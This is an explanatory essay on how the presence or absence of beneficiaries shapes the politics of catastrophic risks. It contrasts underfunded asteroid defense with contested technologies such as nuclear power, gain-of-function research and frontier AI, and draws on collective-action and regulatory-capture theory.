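# Hazards nobody profits from and hazards that come with a valuable technology: how beneficiaries shape the politics of catastrophic risk

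## What does it mean for a hazard to have no beneficiaries?

Catastrophic risks are dangers of harm on a very large scale, up to the extinction of humanity. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species* (2025), notes that some scholars set the threshold at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, and others at the loss of a tenth of the world's population. Some of these dangers, such as an asteroid impact, come from outside human affairs, and no industry profits from them. Others come with things people want. Nuclear power, research that makes viruses more dangerous and the most advanced artificial intelligence produce electricity, knowledge, profits or military strength along with their dangers, so limiting the danger means somebody loses some of those benefits.

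A hazard's beneficiaries are the people, firms, professions or agencies that gain from the activity that creates it. Whether a hazard has beneficiaries may affect who lobbies over it, how soon governments pay to reduce it, and how much evidence they want before they act.

### The impact hazard

A near-Earth object is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it close to Earth's. The *Newsletter December 2026* of the European Space Agency's NEO Coordination Centre lists 43,227 known near-Earth asteroids and 125 near-Earth comets. The harm one could do depends largely on its size. The object that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 was about 19 metres across, and its shock wave sent over 1,000 people to hospital, most of them cut by window glass. One of 50 to 70 metres probably flattened more than 2,000 square kilometres of Siberian forest in 1908. Byers and Boley (2023), who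 give these figures in *Planetary Defence*, expect an asteroid wider than 140 metres, enough to devastate a region, to hit Earth about once every 30,000 years, and one wider than a kilometre about once every 500,000. The asteroid that killed off the non-avian dinosaurs 66 million years ago was about ten kilometres wide.

These intervals are less exact than they look. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) simulated the orbits of five million near-Earth objects over 150 years, and three of them hit Earth. Scaled to the roughly 22,800 objects above 140 metres that they estimate exist, that is about one impact every 11,000 years. Three hits is a small sample, and since 2021 two other teams have estimated a rate less than half as high.

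Astronomers have found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre but fewer than half of those wider than 140 metres. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 discovered above a kilometre, with perhaps 50 left to find, and 11,373 above 140 metres, with about 14,000 left. Congress had set NASA the goal of finding 90 percent of the objects above 140 metres by 2020, but the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) put the share at about 45 percent in April 2025. Hadjara, Pomazan and colleagues (2026), in *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons*, estimate that surveys have found about a tenth of the objects between 45 and 140 metres. None of the known asteroids is a concern for the foreseeable future, according to ESA's *40 000 near-Earth asteroids discovered!* (2025),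 so the worry is about undiscovered ones. In July 2019, astronomers spotted an asteroid between 57 and 130 metres wide one day before it passed Earth at about a sixth of the distance to the Moon.

Planetary defense means finding such objects and preparing to deflect them or limit the damage. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid moon about 150 metres wide, and shortened its orbit by 33 minutes. ESA's Hera probe reached Dimorphos in November 2026 and photographed a crater the size of a stadium. Nugent and colleagues call an impact the only natural disaster that technology could, in theory, prevent.

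### Three technologies that people want

Nuclear power plants supply roughly a tenth of the world's electricity, day and night, with very low carbon emissions. People fear an accident that spreads radioactive material over a wide area, as happened at Chernobyl in 1986 and on a smaller scale at Fukushima in 2011. Neither accident came close to the thresholds for a global catastrophe, but a civilian nuclear programme can also give a state some of the materials and skills it needs for nuclear weapons.

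"Gain-of-function research" is a loose term in biology, but the experiments that cause alarm are those expected to make a pathogen more transmissible or more dangerous. Virologists who do them want to learn which mutations would let an animal virus spread among people, so that health agencies can watch for those mutations and vaccine makers can start work early. Critics fear that an altered pathogen could escape from a laboratory, or that somebody could release one on purpose, and start a pandemic worse than any natural one.

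Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The companies that build these models sell access to them, and they are used to write software, speed up scientific work and serve businesses and armed forces. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three ways AI could lead to catastrophe: more destructive or faster-escalating warfare, quicker progress in other dangerous sciences such as bioengineering, and the loss of human control over a system that can plan better than its makers. Many leading researchers take the last of these seriously, though many others consider it highly unlikely.

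### Where a hazard comes from and who gains from it

Writers on catastrophe usually sort hazards by origin. ÓhÉigeartaigh distinguishes exogenous hazards, such as asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions, which arise without human action, from threats that human activity causes or closely shapes. Classifying a hazard takes some judgement. He counts natural pandemics in the second group because disease spreads through people's contact with each other and with their surroundings. Asteroids are more clearly exogenous, but Byers and Boley observe that the growth of very large cities has made humanity more vulnerable to them.

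A hazard's origin is easy to confuse with whether anyone profits from it. Asteroids are a natural hazard that nobody profits from, while AI is a human-made one that many people profit from. With these familiar examples, a difference that comes from the beneficiaries can look like a difference between nature and technology. Less familiar cases, such as natural hazards that someone profits from and human-made hazards that nobody does, help to distinguish the two.

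| | Nobody gains from what creates the danger | Somebody gains from what creates the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Natural hazard | Asteroid impact | Flooding of homes built on a flood plain |
| Human-made hazard | Toxic waste whose producer has gone | Frontier AI |

Nuclear power and gain-of-function research belong in the same category as frontier AI. An asteroid on course for Earth fairly clearly has no beneficiaries. Hadjara and colleagues mention asteroids as a future source of raw materials, but a mining company would profit from the materials, not from the threat of a collision.

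People create exposure to floods by building houses where the water will go, even though they don't make the river rise. Americans built 844,000 homes on flood plains between 2001 and 2019, according to *A Nationwide Analysis of Community-Level Floodplain Development Outcomes and Key Influences* (Agopian, Hino and colleagues, 2024). Developers earn money from these homes, and local governments collect property tax on them, which earlier researchers found can sway planning decisions. States like Florida also depend on beach tourism, according to the news outlet Grist. Owners who sell may profit too, since *Research reveals homes in floodplains are overvalued by nearly $44 billion*, from SIEPR, an economics institute at Stanford University, suggests that buyers have been paying too much.

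A dispute over one federal flood rule shows the interests involved. In 2024 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) set standards for raising or flood-proofing buildings that it supports. HUD expected each year's new buildings to save between $56.4 million and $324.3 million over forty years through lower insurance premiums, less flood damage and similar gains, according to the Association of State Floodplain Managers' *'A Win for Flood Resilience'*. Home builders and mortgage bankers had raised concerns about the standard. The builders had also fought an Obama-era version, arguing that it would make apartment buildings less affordable, according to NAHB's *HUD Proposes New Federal Flood Risk Management Standards* (2023). By July 2026 HUD was proposing to undo most of the 2024 rule. HUD estimates that this would cut construction costs by $4.5 million to $85 million a year,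 according to the law firm Orrick (2026), and says builders would otherwise pass those costs on to home buyers, many of them on modest incomes.

The two ranges overlap, so they do not prove either side right. They do show that builders get the savings from a weaker rule at once, while residents bear the losses over four decades, and many of those residents have not moved in yet.

Building on flood plains has beneficiaries, yet in most communities new development has not concentrated there. For each of 18,548 communities, Agopian and colleagues divided the share of new development that went onto the flood plain by the flood plain's share of the land available for building. A result above 1 means that development has concentrated on the flood plain, and only 26 percent of communities scored above 1. Local governments probably cannot take all the credit for this restraint, since buyers and lenders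 have their own reasons to avoid land that floods.

Abandoned toxic waste is a hazard that people created but no one still profits from. In the 1970s thousands of drums of industrial chemicals lay rusting at a dump in Bullitt County, Kentucky, known as the Valley of the Drums. The man who had run it was dead. Whoever saved money by sending waste there had already saved it, and no one's income depended on the drums staying where they were. Congress passed the 1980 law known as Superfund partly because of the site. The law makes surviving polluters pay for cleanup and provides a trust fund for cases where the government cannot find one able to pay. For years taxes on oil and chemical companies supplied much of the fund, so there was plenty of argument over who should pay. But nobody needed to defend the dump itself, and in that respect an old waste site is more like an asteroid than a working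 chemical plant.

### Buying protection and giving something up

Governments reduce the risk from asteroids by paying for telescopes, people to calculate orbits and, if necessary, a spacecraft to push an asteroid aside. Nugent and colleagues point out that no near-Earth object discovered so far has a meaningful chance of hitting Earth. Taking these objects out of the calculation lowers the probability of an impact by 38 to 55 percent, depending on how complete one thinks the surveys are. Astronomers achieved this reduction just by establishing that a large part of the population was harmless. The search used public money that could have gone to something else, but no one had to close a factory or stop an experiment.

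The one exception is that protection might require governments to loosen a limit they accepted for good reasons. The best tool against a large object, or one discovered late, might be a nuclear explosive, but a 1963 treaty bans nuclear explosions in space. Byers and Boley find little agreement on whether a state could lawfully use a nuclear explosive for this purpose or on who would decide.

Governments and companies can buy protection against technological hazards too, such as containment buildings, high-security laboratories or tests of an AI model before its release. They can also choose restraint, which means limiting, delaying or giving up the technology. Restraint can remove a danger at its source, which no government can do with the asteroid belt, but it also removes the technology's benefits, and not only for its owners. Electricity customers lose when a reactor closes, and if a coal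 plant replaces it, people living downwind lose as well. A regulator considering restraint therefore has to estimate both the danger it would avert and the good it would prevent, and the people best placed to estimate the good are often those who stand to lose by the decision.

Some of them can also fight it. A constituency is a group organised enough to press its interest on government. Beneficiaries do not always form one. The home builders have, but the future residents of floodplain housing have not. A constituency can also form around protection, as well as around the activity that makes protection necessary. The floodplain managers, whose profession is reducing flood losses, spoke up for the 2024 rule.

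A hazard is ownerless if no firm, profession or agency has a strong stake in continuing or reducing it. A hazard without beneficiaries is not necessarily ownerless, because some groups may have a strong stake in reducing it. NASA has an office for planetary defense, and some astronomers have built careers on the search for asteroids. They gain from work to reduce the hazard rather than from its source, and no other industry shrinks if they succeed.

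Beneficiaries affect the arguments about a hazard as well as the lobbying. When an asteroid's orbit is uncertain, astronomers observe it again, and nobody has a commercial reason to insist that it will miss. But somebody usually does have a reason to insist that a technology is safe when its safety is uncertain, and a government must decide what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Much then depends on who bears the burden of proof, meaning who must produce the evidence and loses the decision if it falls short. Suppose a virologist proposes an experiment and nobody can say with confidence how likely an accident is. The experiment goes ahead if critics must show that it is dangerous, but not if the virologist must show that it is safe.

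Evidence about new technologies falls short of a demanding standard of proof more often than evidence about asteroids does. Nugent and colleagues reprint an astronomer's 1958 estimate of how often objects wider than 130 metres hit Earth, and it lies within the range of estimates made since 2021 for objects above 140 metres. Experts disagree much more about engineered pathogens. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites two researchers who judge the likelihood that such a pathogen would drive humanity to extinction "extremely low", and the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts it as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century. With this much disagreement, neither a developer nor a critic could easily meet that standard of proof.

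## Why do small groups with large stakes have political weight?

In the dispute over the flood rule, the home builders were organised but the future residents were not. Between 1965 and 1980, economists and political scientists developed a theory of why this happens so often. It leads to different predictions for hazards that somebody profits from and hazards that nobody profits from.

### Why large groups stay unorganised

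The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it together, even if they are all rational and want the same thing. Social scientists had taken it for granted that groups would act on common interests much as individuals act on private ones.

Olson's argument starts with a benefit that every member of a group will enjoy whether or not they helped to get it, such as higher wages for a whole trade. Each member weighs the time and money that helping would take against the difference their own help would make. In a large group, one person's help makes almost no difference, and those who don't help still enjoy the benefit if the others succeed. So nobody helps, and the group gets nothing. Economists call this free-riding. Olson thought a large group could escape it in two ways, by forcing people to contribute,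 as a union does with compulsory membership, or by giving contributors something that nobody else can have. A small group may manage without either, though it will usually do less than would be best for the group as a whole.

Suppose a safety rule would cost five firms $2 billion each and save 300 million people $50 each. The firms would lose $10 billion and the public would gain $15 billion, leaving society $5 billion better off. Yet no citizen has a financial reason to spend even a day campaigning for it. If a day's campaigning raised the rule's chances by one in a million, which is generous, it would earn the campaigner a two-hundredth of a cent on average. But a firm could gain by spending $10 million on lobbying against the rule. If that cut the rule's chances by just one percentage point, it would save the firm $20 million on average.

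Free-riding affects the firms too. A $30 million campaign that cut the rule's chances by one percentage point would be worth $100 million to the five firms together but only $20 million to each, so none would pay for it alone. They can solve this by agreeing to pay $6 million each. The public could match that $30 million if 300 million people gave ten cents each, but collecting the money would cost more than it raised.

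Taken strictly, Olson's logic rules out many organisations that exist. The political scientist James Q. Wilson objected in 1973 that voluntary organisations of all sorts are common. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *An Introduction to the Work of James Q. Wilson*, people join them for company, status or the satisfaction of working towards something important. Olson had allowed that altruists might organise, but he thought this rarely mattered in practice.

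Free-riding seems to thin out the groups that speak for diffuse interests without eliminating them. In 2006 a directory of Washington lobbies listed 13,776 organised interests, according to *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter of a Princeton teaching text on political analysis. About 52 percent were corporations, trade associations or professional associations, and 4 percent were public-interest groups. But the number of public-interest groups had more than doubled since 1981, while the number of corporations had grown by 62 percent. The directory doesn't measure influence, and it omits many firms that hire lobbyists.

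### What an industry can buy from government

Olson explained which groups organise, and the economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), asked what those groups get from government. Governments can compel people, which no private firm may do, and Stigler thought an industry might want to use that power to collect subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. In return, the industry gives a political party votes and resources such as campaign contributions, as AI companies now do in American elections.

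Voters put up with this because each policy takes too little money from any one of them to be worth the effort of learning about it. Stigler estimated that American oil import quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year or more, and believed that an informed public would have rejected them in a direct vote. But no such vote takes place. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten determined enemies, while most of the people the refusal helps will never hear of it.

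Stigler concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Scholars now call this regulatory capture, meaning that a regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to oversee. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in his own article.

Stigler's evidence only partly supported his conclusion. The best of it concerns the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where longer railway hauls made trucks less of a threat, and where the roads were good.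 These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The railways clearly mattered, but so did farmers and the state of the roads. Stigler also tested whether larger and more urban occupations obtained licensing laws sooner. He admitted that these results were not robust, and more than half were not statistically significant.

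Sam Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned Stigler's argument into a model and reached a milder conclusion. A politician chooses how many of *N* voters to favour at the expense of the rest. If *n* is the number favoured, the politician's majority *M* is

*M* = *n* × *f* − (*N* − *n*) × *h*

where *f* is the probability that a favoured voter gives support and *h* is the probability that one of the others gives opposition. The first probability rises with the gain to each favoured voter, after the costs of lobbying and organising. The second rises with the loss to each of the others, and falls when the winners spend money on persuading them. Favouring more people adds possible supporters but leaves less for each, so a politician does best by favouring only part of the electorate.

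The politician also has to decide how much to take from the losers. Taking more wins support from the industry but provokes opposition from everyone else. The politician stops when the two balance, which happens before the industry has got all it could, so even a friendly regulator gives an industry less than a well-run private cartel would. Peltzman concluded that regulators will not serve one interest alone. For the imaginary safety rule, his model suggests that the five firms would get a weaker rule more often than no rule, as long as some of the 300 million are following the issue.

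### Four kinds of politics

Wilson thought capture theory was much too simple. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he and nine other authors examined nine regulatory programmes, and he found no single explanation to replace capture theory. According to *Models of Regulation*, a review by DeLong (1982), Wilson wrote that a theory with only one explanation would be about as helpful for regulation as for disease. He instead offered a way of sorting policies by who benefits and who bears the burdens.

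| | A few people gain a lot | Many people gain a little |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people pay a lot** | Interest-group politics: unions and employers fight over safety at work | Entrepreneurial politics: the safety rule that costs five firms $2 billion each |
| **Many people pay a little** | Client politics: sugar growers receive price supports | Majoritarian politics: a government pays to search for asteroids |

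Most of Stigler's cases are client politics, where the winners are organised and the losers hardly notice. For the safety rule, it is the losers who are organised, so the rule will fail unless a legislator, official or campaigner takes up the cause of the winners, who won't do it themselves. Political scientists call such a person a policy entrepreneur.

The table is hard to apply when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall, as is often the case with new technologies. Peter Schuck, another reviewer of the book, asked what happens then, and DeLong considered the question crucial. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* gives the example of future victims of gun violence, who cannot organise because they don't yet know who they are. The same is true of the people whom a laboratory accident would kill and the patients whom the laboratory's work might one day save, whereas the laboratory's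 staff already know that they have a stake in it.

*Assessing the Lay of the Land* replaces Wilson's distinction between concentrated and diffuse interests with one between organised and unorganised groups. On this view, costs and benefits are partly a result of politics, so they are a poor starting point for explaining it. The new distinction suits the study of hazards because the people who benefit from a hazard do not always form a constituency.

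### A programme that nobody fights

Suppose the US government considers spending $300 million, or about 90 cents per resident, on finding asteroids. Nobody will campaign to save 90 cents, and no industry loses customers from the search, so the programme has no organised opponents. But the benefit, a slightly lower chance of disaster, is spread over everyone on Earth and gives nobody much reason to campaign for the programme either. It will have organised supporters only if some group finds a special reason to care.

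Governments also have a reason to leave the job to one another. *Getting Organized and Taking Action*, a companion chapter to *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, treats asteroid defence as a pure public good, meaning that nobody can be shut out of its protection and one country's use of it leaves no less for the rest. In the chapter's model each government divides a budget between a shared asteroid shield and everything else. If every weight in the model equals one, a government chooses its contribution to maximise

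*p* × log(size of the shield) + log(spending on everything else)

where *p* is the probability that an asteroid arrives. The size of the shield depends on what all the governments pay, but each government gives up only its own contribution. A country on its own would spend a share *p*/(1 + *p*) of its budget on the shield. Each of *n* identical countries, expecting the others to pay too, would spend *p*/(*n* + *p*).

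If *p* is 10 percent, an unrealistically high value that makes the numbers easy to see, a lone country would spend 9.1 percent of its budget. Ten countries would spend about 1 percent each, and together they would buy only slightly more protection than the lone country. If the ten could bind one another to a common plan, each would spend 9.1 percent and they would get about nine times as much protection.

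Countries differ in size and wealth, and one with enough at stake may pay for a benefit that all of them share. The chapter borrows an example from the political philosopher Russell Hardin. The billionaire Howard Hughes liked late-night westerns, so he bought the Las Vegas television station to have it show them, and thousands of other viewers got them free. A large, rich country may similarly find it worthwhile to pay for an asteroid defense that also protects everyone else.

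Two predictions follow, and later evidence can test them:

- **Ownerless hazards suffer neglect.** Governments start late and spend little, and hardly anyone lobbies on either side. Generous early funding without a disaster or a committed champion would count against this prediction.
- **Hazards with beneficiaries suffer resistance.** The beneficiaries spend money to defeat limits, or to delay and weaken them. An industry that accepted costly limits without a fight, and without a side payment (something of value in return), would count against this one.

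*Assessing the Lay of the Land* charts the odds of passing a law under each kind of politics, but the chart is an illustration not based on data, and the text leaves open whether entrepreneurial or majoritarian politics offers the poorer chance. An organised champion would have an easier task in asteroid defence, where there would be no organised opponent and the politics would resemble that of the sugar growers. An equally good champion for the safety rule would still have to overcome opposition from five firms.

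Opponents of a bill have a further advantage in the United States. The bill must get through committees, both chambers of Congress, a possible veto and court challenges, and its opponents need to stop it only once. This protects activities that are already legal. If a technology needs permission before anyone may use it, the same obstacles can work against its makers.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

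Some members of an industry sometimes support restrictions on it. The title of economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) refers to supporters of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays in the American South. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the legal shops had to close. Politicians could please both groups while publicly citing only the Baptists' argument.

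The safety rule could attract a bootlegger too. Suppose one of the five firms already meets the new standard. The rule would cost that firm nothing and each of its competitors $2 billion, so the firm might well join the consumer groups in asking for the rule. Susan Dudley, who from 2007 to 2009 headed the White House office that reviews regulations, suggests a similar motive for carmakers in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection of essays by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2022). In 2009 the carmakers stood beside President Obama to endorse tighter fuel-economy standards, which held off both a patchwork of state rules and foreign competitors.

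A rule can be good even if a firm supports it for selfish reasons. If one firm already complies, the imaginary rule costs the industry $8 billion instead of $10 billion, and society's gain rises to $7 billion. Cass Sunstein, who held Dudley's former post from 2009 to 2012, argues in the same collection that only a comparison of costs and benefits can show whether such a rule does good. But the compliant firm might press for a standard stricter than safety requires, because each extra requirement it already meets raises its competitors' costs.

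### Laws that industry failed to stop

If concentrated interests usually won, the United States would have far fewer safety and environmental laws. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) recounts Wilson's example of the car-safety laws that Congress passed in the 1960s over the objections of well-organised business groups. Peltzman, looking back in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, acknowledges that industries also resisted but failed to stop the consumer reforms of the Progressive Era, the labour laws of the New Deal and the social regulation of the 1970s, which included the main federal laws on clean air and water. He concludes that economists still lack a good theory of why regulation begins or ends.

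Sunstein goes further and calls Stigler's general claim false. One of his examples, from thousands of rules he had some part in, is a 2014 requirement for rear-view cameras in new cars. Carmakers strenuously opposed it, and the government expected it to cost more than $600 million a year. He says officials issued such rules because they believed the benefits exceeded the costs. Sunstein chose these examples from his own career as an official, so they are not a neutral sample. They also largely fit the prediction that industries will resist regulation, since most of the regulated industries did object, but they count against the stronger claim that resistance succeeds.

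Two books argue at greater length that diffuse interests can win. In *Regulation and Public Interests* (2008), the legal scholar Steven Croley describes agencies that served the general public against organised opposition, and credits administrative procedures that give officials some independence from lobbyists. The political scientist Gunnar Trumbull argues in *Strength in Numbers* (2012) that diffuse interests win more often than Olson's logic implies, because a policy that plainly serves the public is easier to defend, so activists, officials and sometimes companies form coalitions around it.

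Peltzman argues that industries often lose the fight over whether to have a regulator but do better in the years that follow. Reporters and voters move on after a law passes, while the firms deal with the new agency every week. The Clean Air Act may be an example. Ackerman and Hassler argue in a 1981 book, which DeLong cites, that the act became a multibillion-dollar bail-out for producers of high-sulphur coal. If Peltzman is right, counting the laws that passed understates industry resistance.

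Direct measurement has not settled the matter. Paul Burstein traced what happened to a random sample of the policy proposals before Congress in 1989 and 1990. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* reports that most failed, many attracted no visible campaigning, and no particular tactic reliably predicted success. But Burstein relied on public sources such as newspapers, which miss most quiet lobbying, and he did not record whether each side was organised.

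The political scientist Theodore Lowi offered a different explanation. He classified policies by the kind of coercion they involve, and argued that each kind produces its own politics. Grants and subsidies involve little immediate coercion, so claimants pursue them one by one without much conflict. Regulation restricts what particular people may do, and groups form to fight over it. On this view, the safety rule is contentious because it consists of orders, while an asteroid programme only spends money and so provokes little conflict, whether or not anyone profits from the hazard.

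Comparing asteroids with hazardous technologies can't show whether Lowi or Wilson is right, because asteroids both lack beneficiaries and are the hazard that governments reduce by spending. Cases that separate these two features would help, such as a public subsidy for making a profitable technology safer. Wilson objected that Lowi's categories are hard to tell apart and that business groups often lose regulatory fights. Gustavsson finds a weakness in Wilson's scheme too, which is that how a policy is classified depends on the starting point. Compared with the existing tax, cutting Sweden's rate on a high income bracket from 65 to 60 percent benefits a few people at everyone else's expense, but compared with no tax, the 60 percent rate takes from the few and gives to the many. A limit on an experiment that nobody has done yet raises the same problem, because it takes away nothing that the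 researchers now have, but they may already regard the experiment as theirs to do.

### When scandals and entrepreneurs win

According to Contemporary Thinkers, entrepreneurial politics was unexpectedly powerful in the United States between 1966 and 1994. Wilson thought that new policies usually need a dramatic event, exceptional leadership, a new political elite or a slow change in ideas, and that organised groups can seldom bring these about on their own. A scandal gives an ambitious legislator a villain to denounce and the attention of voters who usually pay little attention. The legislator then has little reason to compromise, because a moderate bill would lose the moral appeal that attracted support.

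But attention fades, so opponents can ask for more study and wait. According to *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, about 80 percent of both Democrats and Republicans favour background checks on people who buy guns at gun shows. Congress has still defeated the proposal several times, even though shootings keep returning it to the news. Opponents can also get a law repealed after it passes. In 1988 officials and other policy entrepreneurs persuaded Congress to add catastrophic coverage to Medicare, the health programme for older Americans. Wealthier pensioners, who had to pay more for it, protested so fiercely that Congress repealed the law.

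Policy entrepreneurs do better when they organise the people who stand to gain. Representative Henry Waxman helped people with rare diseases form an effective lobby, and Congress then passed subsidies for drugs that companies had found too unprofitable to develop. The 1986 tax reform succeeded by closing dozens of loopholes at once and using the revenue to lower tax rates, so taxpayers with much to gain opposed the firms that would lose their exemptions.

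The chapter advises having a complete plan ready for asteroids, because an impact on a city would quickly change the politics. That approach works only for disasters small enough to learn from, because a government that waits for one of the largest disasters before acting will have failed to prevent it.

Protection can also collapse without a scandal, once it becomes too expensive. American truckers lost theirs this way, though an early attempt at reform failed. In 1971 Peltzman served on a government committee that wanted more competition among truckers and railways. Truckers and their union lobbied hard against the plan, while the railways and the businesses that shipped goods, which stood to gain, did little. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, told the committee that most members had a few truckers and a union branch in their districts, and the plan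 died. By 1975 Ford was president, inflation had made lower prices politically valuable, and the government was covering the losses of a bankrupt railway. He asked for a deregulation bill within eighteen months, and within five years everything on the committee's 1971 agenda had become law.

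## Why are hazards that no group owns funded late?

In 2005, Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects 140 metres or wider by 2020, but provided no money for the job. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) reports that NASA's search for near-Earth objects received $3.3 million in 2008, $3.7 million in 2009 and $5.8 million in 2010. That was 0.02 to 0.03 percent of the agency's spending, and for most of this period it was less than NASA headquarters spent on staff travel. The White House had asked for only about $4 million a year, so Congress was not cutting a much larger request.

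By January 2019 astronomers had found 40 percent of the objects, and NASA could no longer meet the deadline. By 2025 they had found only about 45 percent. NASA is counting on an infrared space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to find most of the rest. In 2019 its officials expected such a telescope to reach the 90 percent goal 15 years sooner than telescopes on the ground. NEO Surveyor was still in development in October 2026, according to NASA (2026).

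An earlier search did much better with modest equipment. Congress had wanted 90 percent of the objects wider than a kilometre found by 2008, and astronomers had found nearly 85 percent by 2010, according to *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), a National Research Council report that Congress requested. They used telescopes with mirrors about a metre across. The 2005 goal covered smaller, fainter asteroids, so it required better telescopes and more money, but the budget began to grow quickly only after 2010.

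### Disasters that nobody remembers

People tend to judge a danger by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Asteroid impacts provide few examples, and the National Research Council found no significant loss of life from one in historical times. It warned that the public might not support spending on a threat it could not see.

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) argues in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* that very rare catastrophes lead to a different failure from the familiar "tragedy of the commons", in which people who share a resource, such as a fishery, each take too much and ruin it for everyone. People who share a fishery can see the fish disappearing and may learn to limit their catches, but societies cannot learn from disasters they have not had. Such disasters are also too rare to come to mind, and they would kill so many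 people that the public feels numb to the numbers instead of moved by them.

Wiener's remaining reason is that the law may do little to deter people from causing a catastrophe. Lawsuits and criminal penalties normally encourage people to take care. Wiener and Hamilton's *Interplanetary Risk Regulation* explains that they deter less if the catastrophe would destroy the courts and insurers, or cost far more than the culprit could ever pay. This hardly applies to a natural impact, which has no culprit, but it does apply to laboratories and AI companies. Wiener's theory therefore predicts that governments will neglect rare catastrophes even when somebody profits from the cause. Asteroid impacts are both rare and ownerless, so their history alone cannot show whether rarity or the lack of an owner led to the small budgets.

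The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner put less weight on failures of imagination. According to *Thinking about the indeterminate*, a review of his book *Catastrophe* in Issues in Science and Technology, he thought people could picture such disasters well enough, and many have appeared in films. They struggled with the probabilities, especially where no historical record shows how often the event happens.

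### What voters reward

Politicians also have a reason to wait, because the disaster they pay to prevent will probably come after they leave office. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward preparation for more ordinary disasters, such as floods and hurricanes. For the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, they matched each county's vote with its disaster damage and federal disaster spending over the previous three years. They then compared changes in each county's vote with changes in its spending, after allowing for national swings.

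Disaster relief spending won votes for the president's party, but spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on the vote. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points, and each additional vote cost about $27,000. Federal spending also favored relief, which averaged $3.05 billion a year between 1985 and 2004, compared with $195 million for preparedness.

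Yet preparedness was a good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that raising preparedness spending by 1 percent, or $6.7 million, prevented $49.4 million of damage over the next four-year election cycle. That is about $7 saved per dollar in one cycle, and they put the long-run saving at about $15 per dollar after allowing for interest and depreciation. These are averages, and the next project might save less if governments had already funded the most urgent ones.

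Short-sightedness does not seem to explain the result, despite the article's title. Spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, and voters ignored preparedness projects even when they began and ended within one presidential term. It mattered more who received the money. Relief won votes when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops, but not when it paid for shared needs like clearing debris. An asteroid search makes no direct payments to voters, so on this evidence it would win few votes even if it produced results before the next election.

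Voters may still want prevention. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans in which 69 percent would put preventing disasters ahead of relief and 20 percent preferred the reverse. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention. The sample was not random, and respondents could favor prevention without giving anything up. But the paper also reports that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures.

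The two studies can both be right, because one measured votes and the other measured opinions. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters hear about relief because it follows a disaster that is in the news, but seldom learn who paid for prevention. If so, voters approve of funding an asteroid search but give little credit to the politician who funds it. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention.

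### A small job at a large agency

NASA mainly explores space, and until 2018 the search for dangerous near-Earth objects was a minor item in its planetary science research budget. The search had to compete with planetary missions that had their own scientists and contractors behind them. The National Research Council saw a danger in this arrangement because an object discovered only months before it hit would leave few options. It noted that people expect governments to protect them from an impact, but that governments had been unwilling to pay for a concerted search.

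Other countries could leave asteroid defense to the United States, as the model of a shared asteroid shield predicts. Wiener and Hamilton add that a large country is more likely to be hit, and suggest that self-protection and a wish for prestige may have motivated the DART mission.

International law gives governments another reason to hold back. Wiener and Hamilton write that a country that tried to deflect an asteroid and failed would be liable for the damage on Earth, even if it had done nothing wrong. This liability discourages reckless attempts, but also attempts to help others. Two UN-endorsed international groups share warnings and plan possible missions, but membership is voluntary and no country has to follow their advice.

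### Volcanoes, solar storms and pandemics

Other natural hazards can help show whether rarity or the lack of an owner matters more. In 1815 Mount Tambora in Indonesia erupted, killing tens of thousands of people and cooling the climate enough to ruin harvests in Europe and North America the following year. In *Huge volcanic eruptions*, a 2022 article in Nature, Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani put the chance of another eruption on that scale this century at about one in six. They consider large eruptions hundreds of times more likely than asteroid and comet impacts with a comparable effect on the climate.

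Spending does not reflect those odds. Cassidy and Mani observe that planetary defense receives hundreds of millions of dollars a year, while no coordinated program of that size prepares for the global effects of an eruption. The US Geological Survey spends a few tens of millions of dollars a year on volcanoes, mostly to monitor those in the United States and warn people nearby. The lack of beneficiaries cannot explain why asteroids get more, since no industry profits from either hazard, and neither can rarity, since eruptions are more frequent and easier to remember.

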